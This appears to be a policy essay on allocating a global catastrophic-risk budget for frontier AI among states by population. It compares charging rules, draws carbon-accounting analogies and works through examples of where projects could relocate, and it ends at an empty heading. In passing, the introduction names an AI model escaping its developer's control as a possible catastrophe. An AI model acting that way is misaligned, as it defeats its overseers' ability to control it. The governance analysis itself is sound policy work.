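# Relocating frontier AI development to populous states with unused risk shares

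## Equal per-capita risk shares and how a share goes unused

A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Many researchers, and some of these companies, think such a model could one day cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. Suppose governments responded with a treaty that capped the total risk and divided the permitted amount among states, much as climate negotiators have argued over dividing the right to emit carbon dioxide. If they divided it by population, each state would hold an equal per-capita risk share.

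No existing treaty gives countries equal per-capita shares of AI risk. Under such a treaty, India, Indonesia and Nigeria would hold large shares but have little or no frontier development to use them. The United States would have a great deal of development and a small share, and hubs such as the United Arab Emirates and Singapore would have almost no share at all. A developer whose home country had little of its share left would then have a reason to move to a country with unused share, which might put dangerous work under a weaker regulator.

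### What counts as a frontier project, and as a catastrophe

A frontier project means the training, testing and internal use of one of the most capable AI models, treated as one source of risk. Training is the long computation that sets the model's numerical parameters, or weights. The definition includes internal use because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has access to it. It excludes public use because customers live in every country, so their use is not confined to one state's territory.

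Legislators have mostly identified such models by the amount of computation used to train them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations may pose "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate it. The same paper warns against using that number to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, because computing power (or "compute") is a very imperfect proxy for risk. A regulator can therefore use compute to choose which projects to examine, but not to calculate the probability that should count against a state's risk share.

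California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets the threshold for a "catastrophe" at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, other American bills set it between 50 and 100 deaths, with a similar sum in damage, while the European rules also cover disrupted infrastructure, violated rights and environmental harm.

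The threshold for what counts as a catastrophe strongly affects how much risk is acceptable. Under California's wording, an accident that kills 51 people and an event that kills everyone each count as one catastrophe, but a yearly probability that people might tolerate for the first would be far too high for the second. Even if only extinction counts, the acceptable probability varies widely with the assumptions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models AI as a gamble between economic growth and human extinction, calculates that the highest risk worth accepting is 0.28 percent if the danger comes once, at the moment of an AI takeover. If the danger instead continues and grows with consumption, the model implies that the AI should never be built. No one has yet settled on the number that negotiators would need to agree on.

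### The budget and the formula

The catastrophic risk budget is the total probability of AI-caused catastrophe per year that the agreement would allow the whole world. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for monitoring AI systems inside one organisation, already uses the term "risk budget" on a smaller scale. It sets separate maximum risks for datasets, hardware and models, adds them to get the budget, and requires the system's total risk to stay at or below it. The global budget would have the same structure, with a maximum for each state instead of each component.

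If $B$ is the budget, $P_i$ the population of state $i$ and $P$ the population of the world, the state's equal per-capita share is

$$s_i = B \times \frac{P_i}{P}.$$

No one knows the size of $B$, so it is easier to divide it into 1,000 equal risk units and count those. A state with a tenth of the world's people gets 100 units. India, with somewhat more than a sixth of the world's people, gets somewhat more than 167, and the United States, with about 4 percent, gets about 40.

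The fraction $P_i/P$ comes from environmental accounting, where researchers use it to divide limits on emissions or freshwater use among countries. *Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water* (2024) compares it with grandfathering, which allocates shares by past use, and with rules based on ability to pay or economic output. Grandfathering would give most of the allowance to countries that already build frontier models, so very little would go unused and few developers would need to move. Equal per-capita division allocates by population instead, which leaves unused shares in populous countries with little frontier development.

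A country's share also depends on whether the formula uses this year's population or a projection, and whether it subtracts what the country has used in the past. A projection would favour Nigeria, whose population is growing fast. Subtracting past use would cut the American share further.

### When the risks of separate projects add up

A risk budget adds up the risks of different projects, which is roughly accurate as long as those risks are small and separate.

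Take two projects, each with a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so equals the sum of the two chances minus the chance that both do. If the projects are independent, the second term is one in a million, and the answer is 0.1999 percent instead of 0.2. For any number $n$ of independent projects with risks $p_1$ to $p_n$,

$$1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)\;\approx\;p_1+p_2+\cdots+p_n$$

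when the total is small. Ten projects at 0.1 percent each give 0.996 percent, against a simple sum of 1 percent, and no treaty would fuss over the difference. Ten projects at 10 percent each give 65 percent against a sum of 100, so for large risks the bookkeeping breaks down. (By then the bookkeeping would be the least of anyone's worries.)

The shakier assumption is that the projects fail independently. Suppose all ten developers rely on the same safety test, and a blind spot in that test accounts for each project's entire 0.1 percent risk. Then either all ten projects fail in the same year or none does. The chance of any catastrophe in a given year is 0.1 percent, so the ledger's 1 percent overstates it tenfold. But a year with any catastrophe now has ten, so the sum still gives the right expected number of catastrophes per year.

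A copied model may not count against anyone's share, because whoever copies the weights, by theft or with permission, gets the model and all its flaws without training anything. An assessor could count the chance of theft, and the harm a thief might do, against the original project's share. But if the regime also counts the copy against the second holder's share, it counts part of the same risk twice.

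Projects can also make each other riskier. A developer that sees a rival about to overtake it may cut its testing short, so its risk depends partly on what its rivals do. The sum of the projects' risks is an upper bound on the chance of at least one catastrophe only if each project's risk takes into account what the others are doing. If assessors estimate each risk as if the rest of the industry did not exist, the sum can be too low.

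Carbon accounting has few or none of these problems, because a tonne of carbon dioxide can be measured at the chimney and warms the planet about equally wherever it is emitted. For AI risk, the additive ledger is still a fair approximation when there are a modest number of low-risk projects under separate developers. But it is a convention, and a ledger that balances does not establish that the world's true risk is within the budget.

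### Why populous states would have a share to spare

A state's unused share is its share minus the risk of the projects that the agreement charges to that state. If a state has a share of 100 units and one project of 30 units, 70 units are unused, and if it has no projects, all 100 are unused. A state whose projects' total risk exceeds its share has overdrawn it, and must shrink the projects, obtain more allowance or lose some of the projects to other states.

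Most states would have no project, because frontier development happens in so few places. According to the latest figures on Poleg's public data dashboard, from August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. His figures are based on the model database of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, and the database includes only a selection of models.

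The same two countries lead in counts of models. For 2025, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 notable models for the United States, 30 for China, 5 for South Korea, and one each for Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Stanford HAI's website gives 59 for the United States and 35 for China, which leaves the ratio between them almost unchanged. "Notable" is a broad category, since a model can qualify through citations or historical interest. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has been American, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind.

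China is unusual among populous states in having both a very large risk share and a serious AI industry. How much of the share its developers would use depends on how a frontier project is defined. If a project must match the best model in the world to count, China's share might go unused. If the threshold is a fixed number of training operations, Chinese developers could reach it as others can, and so use some of the share.

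The hardware is also concentrated in a few countries. The United States had about three-quarters of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, and China had 15 percent, according to Epoch AI. More recent evidence does not suggest that the rest of the world has caught up. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in June that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single site in Indiana, and that Australia, Italy and South Korea have no major known concentration of AI chips in operation. Africa has less than 1 percent of the world's AI compute according to *LLM Harms* (2025), so Nigeria has very little.

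Chips are only indirect evidence, because Epoch AI also estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. A country can have many data centres and still use none of its share. India may soon be an example, since Epoch AI's 2025 list includes a one-gigawatt data centre that Reliance Industries planned at Jamnagar for 2027. The data centre would use part of India's share if someone trained a frontier model there, but not if it only answered customers' queries.

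### Whether anyone has proposed such a scheme

Nobody appears to have published a plan that divides a catastrophic risk budget among states by population, but existing proposals for other purposes contain its components.

Treaty proposals mostly limit hardware and computation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) categorizes the policies in eight detailed proposals. The categories include on-site inspectors, chip registries and caps on chip production, but not national risk shares. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets its limits in computing operations because these are fairly easy to define and measure. The paper concedes that no one can confidently predict a new AI's capabilities before it is trained. This is a bigger problem for a risk budget than for the treaty, because an assessor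 would have to estimate each project's risk as a probability before the project starts.

The draft also cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which gave each of five powers its own limit on warship tonnage. Those limits roughly followed existing fleet strength, so the treaty is a precedent for grandfathering. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes sorting states by the quality of their rules. A state without a certified regime for frontier AI could not import advanced chips, whatever its population.

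Other proposals adapt carbon markets to AI but give the allowances to companies. The closest in spirit is Christoph (2026), *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, which proposes a cap on the compute for high-stakes training runs and permits that developers can trade. A risk multiplier would increase the number of permits required of developers with weak safeguards. Poorer countries would hold no shares but would receive auction revenue, which could pay for auditors and testing facilities. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) also proposes a market in allowances, but its aim is to make AI more efficient. A proposal published on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would divide the damages from a catastrophe among all frontier firms in proportion to their riskiness, but would not cap the total risk.

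*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) quotes "Plan A", a scenario by Larsen and colleagues in which countries agree to cap their production of robots and computing hardware, and companies buy permits at auction and trade them. The caps are measured in machines rather than probabilities, and the quoted passage has no rule about population.

### Moving the share or moving the project

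Suppose a developer wants to start a project that will use 30 units of risk, but its state has none left and India has far more than 30 to spare. In a trade, the developer's government could buy 30 units from India. The units would move to the developer's state, and the project could stay there with the same building, staff and inspectors.

*Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (2025) describes a similar scheme on a small scale. A group of navigating agents shares one limit on total risk, which the planner can begin by dividing equally. One method then transfers allowance from agents with slack to agents that have no feasible route without more. Another treats risk as a traded good and balances demand against the total. Both methods can give an agent a larger allowance without it having to become a different agent.

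The alternative is relocation, in which the developer carries out the project in India and uses India's units there. Relocation and trade both use 30 of India's units and result in the same world total. But relocation gives a different government, India's, the power to inspect or stop the project, and that government may be better or worse able to do so.

If units could be traded freely and cheaply, few developers would relocate, since buying 30 units would surely cost less than moving a frontier developer abroad. Relocation becomes worth considering when the agreement forbids trade, perhaps because governments don't want to be seen selling permission to endanger everybody, or when the states with spare units refuse to sell. A government might well refuse, since it could reasonably prefer the engineers, tax revenue and influence over the technology that it hopes to gain by hosting a project.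 Even then, relocation makes room for a project only if the agreement counts the project's risk against the share of the state where the work happens, rather than the state where the company has its headquarters.

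## Which state a project is charged to

The charging rule determines which state's share a project uses up, and so whether a developer gains anything by moving. Suppose the developer of the 30-unit project is American, the United States has no units left, and the developer rents a data centre in India. If the agreement charges the developer's home state, the United States still needs 30 units it doesn't have, so renting in India doesn't help the developer.

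### Four charging rules

One can write any charging rule as a set of weights. Let $r_j$ be the assessed risk of project $j$, meaning the risk that an assessor assigns to it, and let $w_{ij}$ be the fraction of that risk that the agreement charges to state $i$. The state then uses up

$$u_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,r_j,\qquad\text{where}\quad \sum_i w_{ij}=1\ \text{for every project.}$$

If a project's weights added up to less than one, part of its risk would not be charged to any state. If they added up to more than one, the world would run out of units before using the whole budget.

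The territory rule charges a project entirely to the state where its processors are located. A developer can therefore lower its home state's charge by renting processors abroad, without moving its staff. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, point out that large computing providers already have data centres in many countries that customers can use remotely, which could make it easier for business to shift to places with lighter regulation. The main argument for the rule is that the state charged can also send inspectors to the building or cut its power. That state would also have few projects to follow. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and they do so once or twice a year. Governments could find these runs by requiring reports of large data centres and large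 foreign cloud jobs.

The home-state rule assigns a project's whole weight to the state where the developer is registered and the people who control it are based. If these are different states, the weight should go to the one where those people are based, because registering a company somewhere costs little more than a filing fee. A developer could lower the charge by moving its headquarters, or by selling the project to a nominally independent foreign company and licensing the model back. Heim and colleagues mention Ireland, which attracted multinationals with low corporate taxes. A state with spare units could court developers in the same way.

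One argument for the home-state rule is that governments already claim authority over their companies abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes two principles of international law that bear on data centres. The territorial principle lets a state regulate conduct on its soil or with substantial effects there, and the nationality principle lets it regulate its own people and companies wherever they act. The paper's dataset of 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States suggests how far the nationality principle could reach. American companies operate 18 percent of the projects, but these account for 48 percent of the total investment value, the paper's rough proxy for computing capacity. The dataset has no identified operator for another 36 percent of the value. An operator is often only the developer's landlord,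 but its nationality may still give the United States legal authority over a data centre that a purely territorial ledger would treat as foreign.

The use rule divides the charge among states in proportion to how much of the model's use takes place in each. The risk still comes from training, testing and internal use, and customers' locations only determine which states are charged for it. A developer could lower a state's charge by withholding the model from customers there. OpenAI already limits free access to a list of supported countries, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls on AI models in operation. One argument for the rule is fairness, since the people who benefit from the model use up their own allowance. It also has a precedent in California, whose AI laws depend on where the user is. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) gives the example of SB 942, which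 covers systems with more than a million monthly users that are publicly accessible in the state, wherever the company has its headquarters. But an assessor has to charge a project before it starts, when it has no customers, and a model used only inside the company will never have any.

The split rule combines the others in fixed proportions. If $T_{ij}$, $H_{ij}$ and $U_{ij}$ are the weights under the territory, home-state and use rules, then

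$$w_{ij}=a\,T_{ij}+b\,H_{ij}+c\,U_{ij},\qquad a+b+c=1.$$

A developer that moves only its computing changes only $T$, so its home state's charge falls by $a\,r_j$. For the 30-unit project, the reduction is 30 units under the pure territory rule, where $a=1$, 15 units if $a$ is one half, and nothing if $a$ is zero, because the charging rule then ignores territory.

Even a partial reduction may be useless. If $a$ and $b$ are each one half, the move to India leaves 15 units charged to the United States, which has none left, so the project still cannot start. A developer facing a split rule would move whichever component is cheapest to move, probably the computing, and hope that its home state can find room for the rest. In the rule's favour, it gives both governments a reason to watch the project, and it suits a world in which, as Richardson and colleagues note, several governments may claim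 authority over the same data centre. Its drawback is that negotiators would have to agree on the proportions as well as on the budget. (Charging two states is also different from requiring both to approve a project, which a treaty could do under any of these rules.)

### The rules in hard cases

Suppose an American company trains a model in India while its staff stay in California. The territory rule charges the whole project to India, and the home-state rule charges it all to the United States. India's officials can enter the data centre and switch it off, but the engineers who understand the training run and can change it remotely are in California, under American law. Heim and colleagues warn that providers with data centres abroad can face contradictory demands from the host and home governments. The United States passed its CLOUD Act in 2018 after difficulties in obtaining data that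 American providers had stored in foreign data centres. If India ordered the company to hand over its training logs and the United States forbade it, the territory rule would still charge the project to India's share during the dispute.

Suppose a developer spreads one training run over three countries. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026) reports that recent algorithms could make frontier-scale training possible on scattered hardware, although developers prefer large clusters, where chips exchange data faster and technicians can maintain everything in one place. The obvious way to apply the territory rule is to charge each country for its share of the computation. If the three sites do 50, 30 and 20 percent of the work, the project's 30 units divide into 15, 9 and 6.

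A model's risk does not divide neatly among the sites that host it. If the smallest site holds a full copy of the weights, a thief who breaks in there gets the whole model, yet the host state is charged for only a fifth of the risk. Splitting the charge also invites evasion. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* describes $10^{26}$ operations of training compute as a standard trigger for extra scrutiny. A run of $1.2\times10^{26}$ operations split equally among three countries puts $4\times10^{25}$ in each, so regulators who look only at their own territory could all miss it. Heim and colleagues compare this with money launderers who break up their transactions. They say one provider can fairly easily detect a run spread across its own data centres, but detection is much harder when the developer uses several providers. The treaty would therefore have to add up the whole run before dividing the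 charge.

In the third case, a fund from the United Arab Emirates pays for a computing campus in Indonesia, and an American developer trains a model there. The territory rule charges Indonesia, and the home-state rule charges the United States. None of the four rules charges a state for financing a project, so the Emirates are charged only if their own customers use the model. *Beyond Training* reports a classification of control over computing by territory, the provider's nationality and the chip vendor's nationality, which also leaves out the financier.

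Whether this omission matters depends on what the fund gets in return for its money. If it receives rent or dividends, leaving it out seems right, since a passive shareholder has little influence on the model's safety. If its contract lets it choose what to train, or entitles it to the weights, the Emirates have in effect bought the use of Indonesia's share. The territory rule would let them do so without limit. The home-state rule would charge the project to the Emirates if the assessor looked through the contracts and concluded that the fund controlled the developer. Such arrangements would probably be common, as more than two-thirds of the 775 projects in Richardson and colleagues' dataset involve a government or company from another country.

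Suppose a company trains a model in Nigeria and copies the weights to the United States for internal use. If the agreement charges projects by place of training, the whole project is charged to Nigeria. But a frontier project includes internal use, and the computers that run the model for the company's staff are in the United States. Suppose the assessor attributes 12 of the project's 30 units to training and testing and 18 to internal use. A consistent territory rule then charges 12 units to Nigeria and 18 to the United States. If the United States has no units left, the company can train the model in Nigeria but cannot use it internally in the United States.

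*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines two US federal bills from 2024, the VET AI Act and the PREPARED for AI Act, which define a "deployer" to include a company that operates an AI system for itself. A treaty could cover the second charge by borrowing that definition and counting internal use as a separate activity with its own location.

### Risk that arises after the first phase of training

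The Nigerian case gets harder if the company copies the weights earlier. Developers build a model in phases. First, in pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Running the finished model is called inference, and a "reasoning" model can do better on difficult problems by using more computation at that stage.

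Each later phase starts from a file of weights that the company can send to another country. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argued that regulators had relied too heavily on the scale of pretraining, just as leading companies were turning to reasoning for further gains. Caputo doubted that the European Union's threshold, which counts the cumulative compute used for training, would capture this new source of capability unless regulators stretched its wording quite far. Part of his case was that pretraining might be reaching a limit, which other researchers disputed at the time. The problem for a charging rule arises as long as the later phases add a good deal of capability, even if pretraining keeps improving too.

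They can also add much of the risk. A model may be fairly harmless after pretraining and acquire dangerous skills in reinforcement learning. Internal use may give the model access to the company's code and computers, and can continue for years after training ends. Suppose pretraining accounts for only 3 of the 12 units of risk for training and testing. A company that pretrains in Nigeria and does everything else in California then places 3 units of risk in Nigeria and 27 in the United States. A rule based on where the first training run takes place would charge Nigeria for all 30.

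Charging each phase to the state where it happens would solve most of this, if assessors could locate each phase. For commercial services, *Beyond Training* rates the confinement of inference to named regions as deployable now, and cloud providers can keep the records in the same region. Internal use on a developer's own machines would be harder to trace without inspectors inside the company. Assessors would also have to divide a project's risk among its phases, although they can barely estimate the total. A developer would have an incentive to argue that the risk lies in whichever phase it carries out abroad.

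### How carbon accounts deal with the same question

Governments have faced a similar choice in counting greenhouse gas emissions. British statisticians publish three national totals, which correspond closely to the first three charging rules. The territorial account counts emissions inside the country, whoever owns the source. The residence account counts emissions by British residents and British-registered businesses, wherever they occur. The consumption account, or carbon footprint, counts emissions from production, minus those that went into exports, plus those that went into imports. British statisticians call the residence account "production-based", but many others use that term for the territorial account.

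| Charging rule for AI risk | Nearest carbon account | UK total for 2023, million tonnes of CO₂ equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Territorial | 384 |
| Home state | Residence | about 480 |
| Use | Consumption | 699 |

The first figure follows from the 2024 total and the fall since the previous year, both given in the British energy department's annual release, *2024 UK Greenhouse Gas Emissions, Final Figures* (DESNZ, 2026). The second follows in the same way from *UK Environmental Accounts* (2026) by the Office for National Statistics, which also reports the third. Part of the gap between the first two is technical. For example, the residence account includes emissions from burning biomass. But the consumption total is 82 percent higher than the territorial one for the same country in the same year.

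The choice of account also affects how much progress a country appears to have made. Between 1990 and 2023, British territorial emissions fell by about half and the footprint by about a quarter. ONS (2025) suggests that the larger territorial fall may reflect Britain's shift from manufacturing to services and greater reliance on imports. When a British factory closes and its customers buy the same goods from abroad, its emissions leave the territorial account, but the new producer's emissions enter the footprint. Similarly, if an American developer trains in India for American customers, the charge to the United States falls under the territory rule but would barely change under the use rule.

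Treaties have nevertheless mostly used the territorial account. Owen (2026), in *Consumption-based accounts for the UK, 1990 to 2023*, attributes this to national sovereignty and notes that no country has to report its consumption emissions officially. An AI agreement would probably do the same, since governments would be reluctant to take responsibility for buildings they cannot enter. If so, the home-state figures should also be published, even if they are not binding. Our World in Data's *How do CO2 emissions compare when we adjust for trade?* explains why a second account is useful. If a country's territorial emissions fall while its consumption emissions rise, it may only have moved its emissions elsewhere.

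Our World in Data's *Per capita consumption-based CO₂ emissions* (2026) counts emissions from international flights and shipping in the world total but assigns them to no country, because governments have never agreed whether to charge, for instance, the country of departure or of arrival. To avoid a similar gap, a charging rule for AI would need to cover data centres on ships or in orbit. Otherwise, developers would have a reason to build them.

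The comparison with carbon fails for exports. A steelworks emits carbon while making the steel, and the customer abroad receives only steel. Exported model weights are still dangerous, since the buyer can misuse them or lose control of the model. Risk accounting therefore has to track the weights after export, whereas carbon accounting can charge for production once.

### Real and paper relocation

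The territory rule and the split rule both give projects a reason to move, so both need a test of whether a project has really moved. Fishing law has used a similar test, requiring a "real economic link" between a boat and the state whose quota it uses, and the clothing trade has had rules of origin. For a frontier project, the test should be based on the risk that counts against the host state's share.

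Relocation is real when the work that creates the charged risk takes place in the host state and that state's government could end it by acting on its own territory. A company that trained, tested and used its model in India, and kept all the weights there, would meet both conditions even if its shareholders were American. If either condition fails, the relocation is only on paper, even though the host state's share bears the charge. In the first hard case, India could switch off the data centre, but if the engineers in California had last night's copy of the weights, they could resume the run in another country the next morning.

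## Which states would gain and lose room to host

Suppose an agreement uses the territory rule, counts only real relocations and forbids states to trade risk units. Suppose also that the world has five frontier projects, all in the United States, and that an assessor counts each as using 15 of the 1,000 units. The populations used here are real, but the projects and their unit figures are hypothetical.

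The probability that 15 units represents depends on the size of the budget. If the world allowed a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per year, a 15-unit project would carry a 0.015 percent chance, or about one in 6,700.

### The shares in a worked example

A state with a share of $s_i$ units has room for

$$n_i=\left\lfloor \frac{s_i}{r}\right\rfloor$$

projects that each cost $r$ units. The brackets mean rounding down, because a state can't host four-fifths of a project. The United States has 42 units, and 42 divided by 15 is 2.8, so it can host two.

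| State | Population, millions | Share, units | Projects hosted now | Room for further projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,477 | 178 | 0 | 11 |
| China | 1,413 | 170 | 0 | 11 |
| United States | 349 | 42 | 5 | None (three too many) |
| Indonesia | 288 | 35 | 0 | 2 |
| Nigeria | 242 | 29 | 0 | 1 |
| United Arab Emirates | 11 | 1.4 | 0 | None |
| Singapore | 6 | 0.7 | 0 | None |

The first five rows use Worldometer's 2026 populations. The Emirati figure comes from Trading Economics, and Singapore's is a round number. Using the UN-based populations for the end of 2025 in DataReportal's *Digital 2026* instead would change the large shares by about two units at most and would not change the number of projects.

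The American projects need 75 units between them, so three of the five must stop or move unless their developers can make them much less risky. India could take all three and still have room for eight more.

Indonesia and Nigeria could also host relocated projects because their shares, though smaller than that of the United States, are unused. Indonesia's share is large enough for two projects, the same number as the American share, because the 7 extra units the United States gets for its larger population are not enough for a third. If Indonesia already hosted two projects, it would have 5 units left, too few for another.

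Rounding matters even more for Nigeria, which is less than one unit short of room for a second project. If its population and the world's keep growing at their present rates, Nigeria would reach the required 30 units within about three years. China's population is shrinking, and in three or four years its share would fall below the 165 units needed for eleven projects. A treaty that updated the shares annually would therefore need a rule for what happens to a project when its host's share drops below the amount the project needs.

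China gains as many places as India. For simplicity, the example gives China no projects of its own, but each Chinese project that met the definition would take up one of its eleven places. American developers would probably not move there, given the rivalry between the two governments and American controls on chip exports. But Chinese developers could expand to eleven projects without leaving home, while the United States could host only two. American negotiators would surely object to that more than to India's gains, and it may be the biggest political obstacle to dividing the budget by population.

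The five projects use only 75 of the 1,000 units in the world budget, which could cover 66 such projects if it were not divided among states. Once it is divided, a state needs about 1.5 percent of the world's population, or 125 million people, to host even one. On Worldometer's figures, only eleven states have that many. Besides the five largest in the table, Pakistan has room for two projects, and Brazil, Bangladesh, Russia, Ethiopia and Mexico have room for one each. Japan falls short by 0.3 units. Britain gets about 8 units, and no member of the European Union has enough on its own.

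The eleven states could host 34 projects, 22 of them in India and China. These projects would use 510 of the 1,000 units. Of the other 490, about 418 belong to states too small to host a project, and the rest are remainders that larger states can't use. In practice, dividing the units among states makes the agreement about twice as strict as its headline number. Someone who worries mainly about catastrophe might welcome that, since the world's risk is lower when units go unused.

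### How the result depends on the charge

The figure of 15 units per project is arbitrary, and the outcome is sensitive to it. If each of the five American projects used no more than 8.4 units, all five would fit within the United States' share and none would need to move.

| Charge per project, units | United States | India | China | Indonesia | Nigeria | World, if undivided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
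| 5 | 8 | 35 | 34 | 6 | 5 | 200 |
| 15 | 2 | 11 | 11 | 2 | 1 | 66 |
| 30 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 33 |
| 150 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The last row could describe either much riskier projects or a stricter treaty. Because a unit is a fixed fraction of the budget, cutting the budget to a tenth means the same project would use 150 units instead of 15. The five projects would then need 750 units, which is still within the world total, but only India and China, the two most populous countries, could host any, and only one each. A stricter agreement would therefore leave fewer countries able to legally host frontier development. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore could not host a project in any row.

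Developers could reduce the risk of their projects, for instance by training smaller models or adding safeguards, but a 15-unit project would have to lose more than nine-tenths of its assessed risk to fit the Emirati share. If the developer did this mainly by shrinking the model, the model would probably no longer be a frontier model.

### Where the computers are

A state with spare units still needs compute to run the project. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that only about 18 percent of AI compute since 2022 has been outside the United States and China.

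The industry measures a data centre by the electrical power it can supply to its computers. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes a 100-megawatt (MW) site as large but no longer big enough for frontier training. The largest AI site in operation, in New Carlisle, Indiana, is owned by Amazon and used by Anthropic. It has about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

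All of India's data centres together had about 1,200 MW of capacity in April 2025, according to Takshashila Institution's *Building India's Data Centres* (2025). That is little more than New Carlisle alone has, and much of India's capacity presumably runs ordinary business software. The Indian government also subsidises access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. Its Press Information Bureau reported more than 38,000 of them in February 2026, at 65 rupees an hour, and Digital India still gave the same number in November.

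Even if all those chips were Nvidia H100s, a common benchmark, they would have about 3 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, which Epoch AI estimates is equivalent to 1.1 million H100s. The Indian chips are also meant for start-ups and universities to share, so no single developer would have them all. An undated trade report, *MeitY adds 24,000 GPUs to strengthen AI innovation*, gives a total of 62,000 and a target of 200,000. But official totals may include chips that are not yet working. According to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*, the programme had approved the purchase of 34,333 GPUs by mid-2025 and installed about half of them.

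India plans far more data centre capacity than it has built. Knight Frank's *India Data Centre Market Update* counts 322 MW under construction and more than 8,000 MW committed or planned, for data centres of all kinds. Takshashila Institution quotes a forecast of 17,000 MW by 2030. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, lists announced Indian AI projects of 3,000, 1,000 and 1,000 MW. Data Center Map's *Meta Jamnagar* still listed a smaller project, a 168 MW site that Meta and Reliance intend to build in Gujarat, as "announced" in June 2026.

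The United Arab Emirates has the opposite problem, since it may soon have the computers but will not have the units. OpenAI is due to use Stargate UAE, a campus under construction in Abu Dhabi whose chips will probably belong to the Emirati company G42. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated in November 2026, lists no computing power in operation there, although its latest satellite image is a year old. It projects 200 MW for December 2026 and 1,000 MW for early 2028, at a total cost of about $38 billion. Data Center Map's *Stargate UAE* gives the third quarter of 2026 as the intended date for the first 200 MW, so the opening has probably slipped. (A similar data centre in Ajman, also in the Emirates, is more than a year late.)

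OpenAI could answer its customers' queries from the finished campus without using any units, but training a 15-unit model there would exceed the Emirati share of 1.4 units by more than 13. Plans for the site go up to 5,000 MW, the same as the three Indian announcements combined, but India's share would be 178 units.

Indonesia, Nigeria and Singapore are harder to measure. None of them appears in Europe 2031's list of announced projects of 1,000 MW or more. Epoch AI's inventory covers 96 large AI data centres, mostly American, and its overview names only two foreign ones, both in Malaysia. Epoch AI warns that its coverage is incomplete and that sites below 100 MW are especially hard to find, so all three countries may have AI chips that the inventory misses. It is less likely to miss a site big enough for frontier training. Africa as a whole is estimated to have less than 1 percent of the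 world's AI compute, which also makes such a site in Nigeria less likely.

DayOne Nusajaya, one of the two Malaysian sites, is the fifth largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's ranking, with 473 MW. It is in Johor Bahru, across a narrow strait from Singapore. A company could keep its offices in Singapore and its computers in Johor Bahru, but under the territory rule the project would then count against Malaysia's share. Malaysia has about 36 million people and would get only about 4 units.

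If the agreement took effect now, the three surplus American projects would have plenty of unused shares to move into abroad but very few sites where they could run. These figures give no sign of a frontier-size site operating in India, let alone in Indonesia or Nigeria. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that getting a data centre from approval to running chips takes two to three years in most of the countries they studied. India's unused share is therefore useful mainly to a developer planning several years ahead that can bear the costs and legal difficulties of moving.

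Hosting computers would not necessarily make India a developer of frontier models. As *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out, a computer's location doesn't determine who uses it. Meta's plan in Gujarat and OpenAI's in Abu Dhabi would both place an American company's computing abroad. India could use part of its risk share on such a project and gain a data center and some tax revenue, but few of the engineers.

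### The small hubs' objection

The Emirates and Singapore could fairly complain that the scheme penalizes them for their small populations and not for anything they have done. Singapore would have no room for a project even with the best inspectors in the world, while a populous state with no inspectors would have room for several.

A less populous state could also argue that the scheme holds it to a stricter safety standard. India can accept a project with an assessed risk of 15 units, but the Emirates could accept one only if it were about eleven times safer, and Singapore only if it were about twenty-one times safer. Yet the project is equally dangerous to the rest of the world wherever it takes place.

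Defenders of the formula would reply that the share expresses the equal claims of people and is not a reward for governments. Every state gets about 0.12 units per million inhabitants. To give the Emirates room for one project, the treaty would have to give each resident eleven times the claim of an Indian. Nor could it offer every state a minimum of 15 units, since the 193 members of the United Nations would then need 2,895 units, nearly three times the whole budget. (The claims belong to residents, strictly speaking. Most people in the Emirates are foreign nationals, and a formula that counted only citizens would leave the country with a much smaller share.)

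This reply justifies the size of the share, but it doesn't make the share usable. A small country with a small carbon allowance can still run a small power station. Frontier projects only come in large sizes, so an Emirati resident has the same claim on paper as an Indian but gets nothing for it. The reply also doesn't answer the complaint about conduct. A treaty could address that by adding separate conditions on who may host, such as certified safety rules, but those conditions could only take places away from badly run populous states, not give any to Singapore.

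### Pooling small shares

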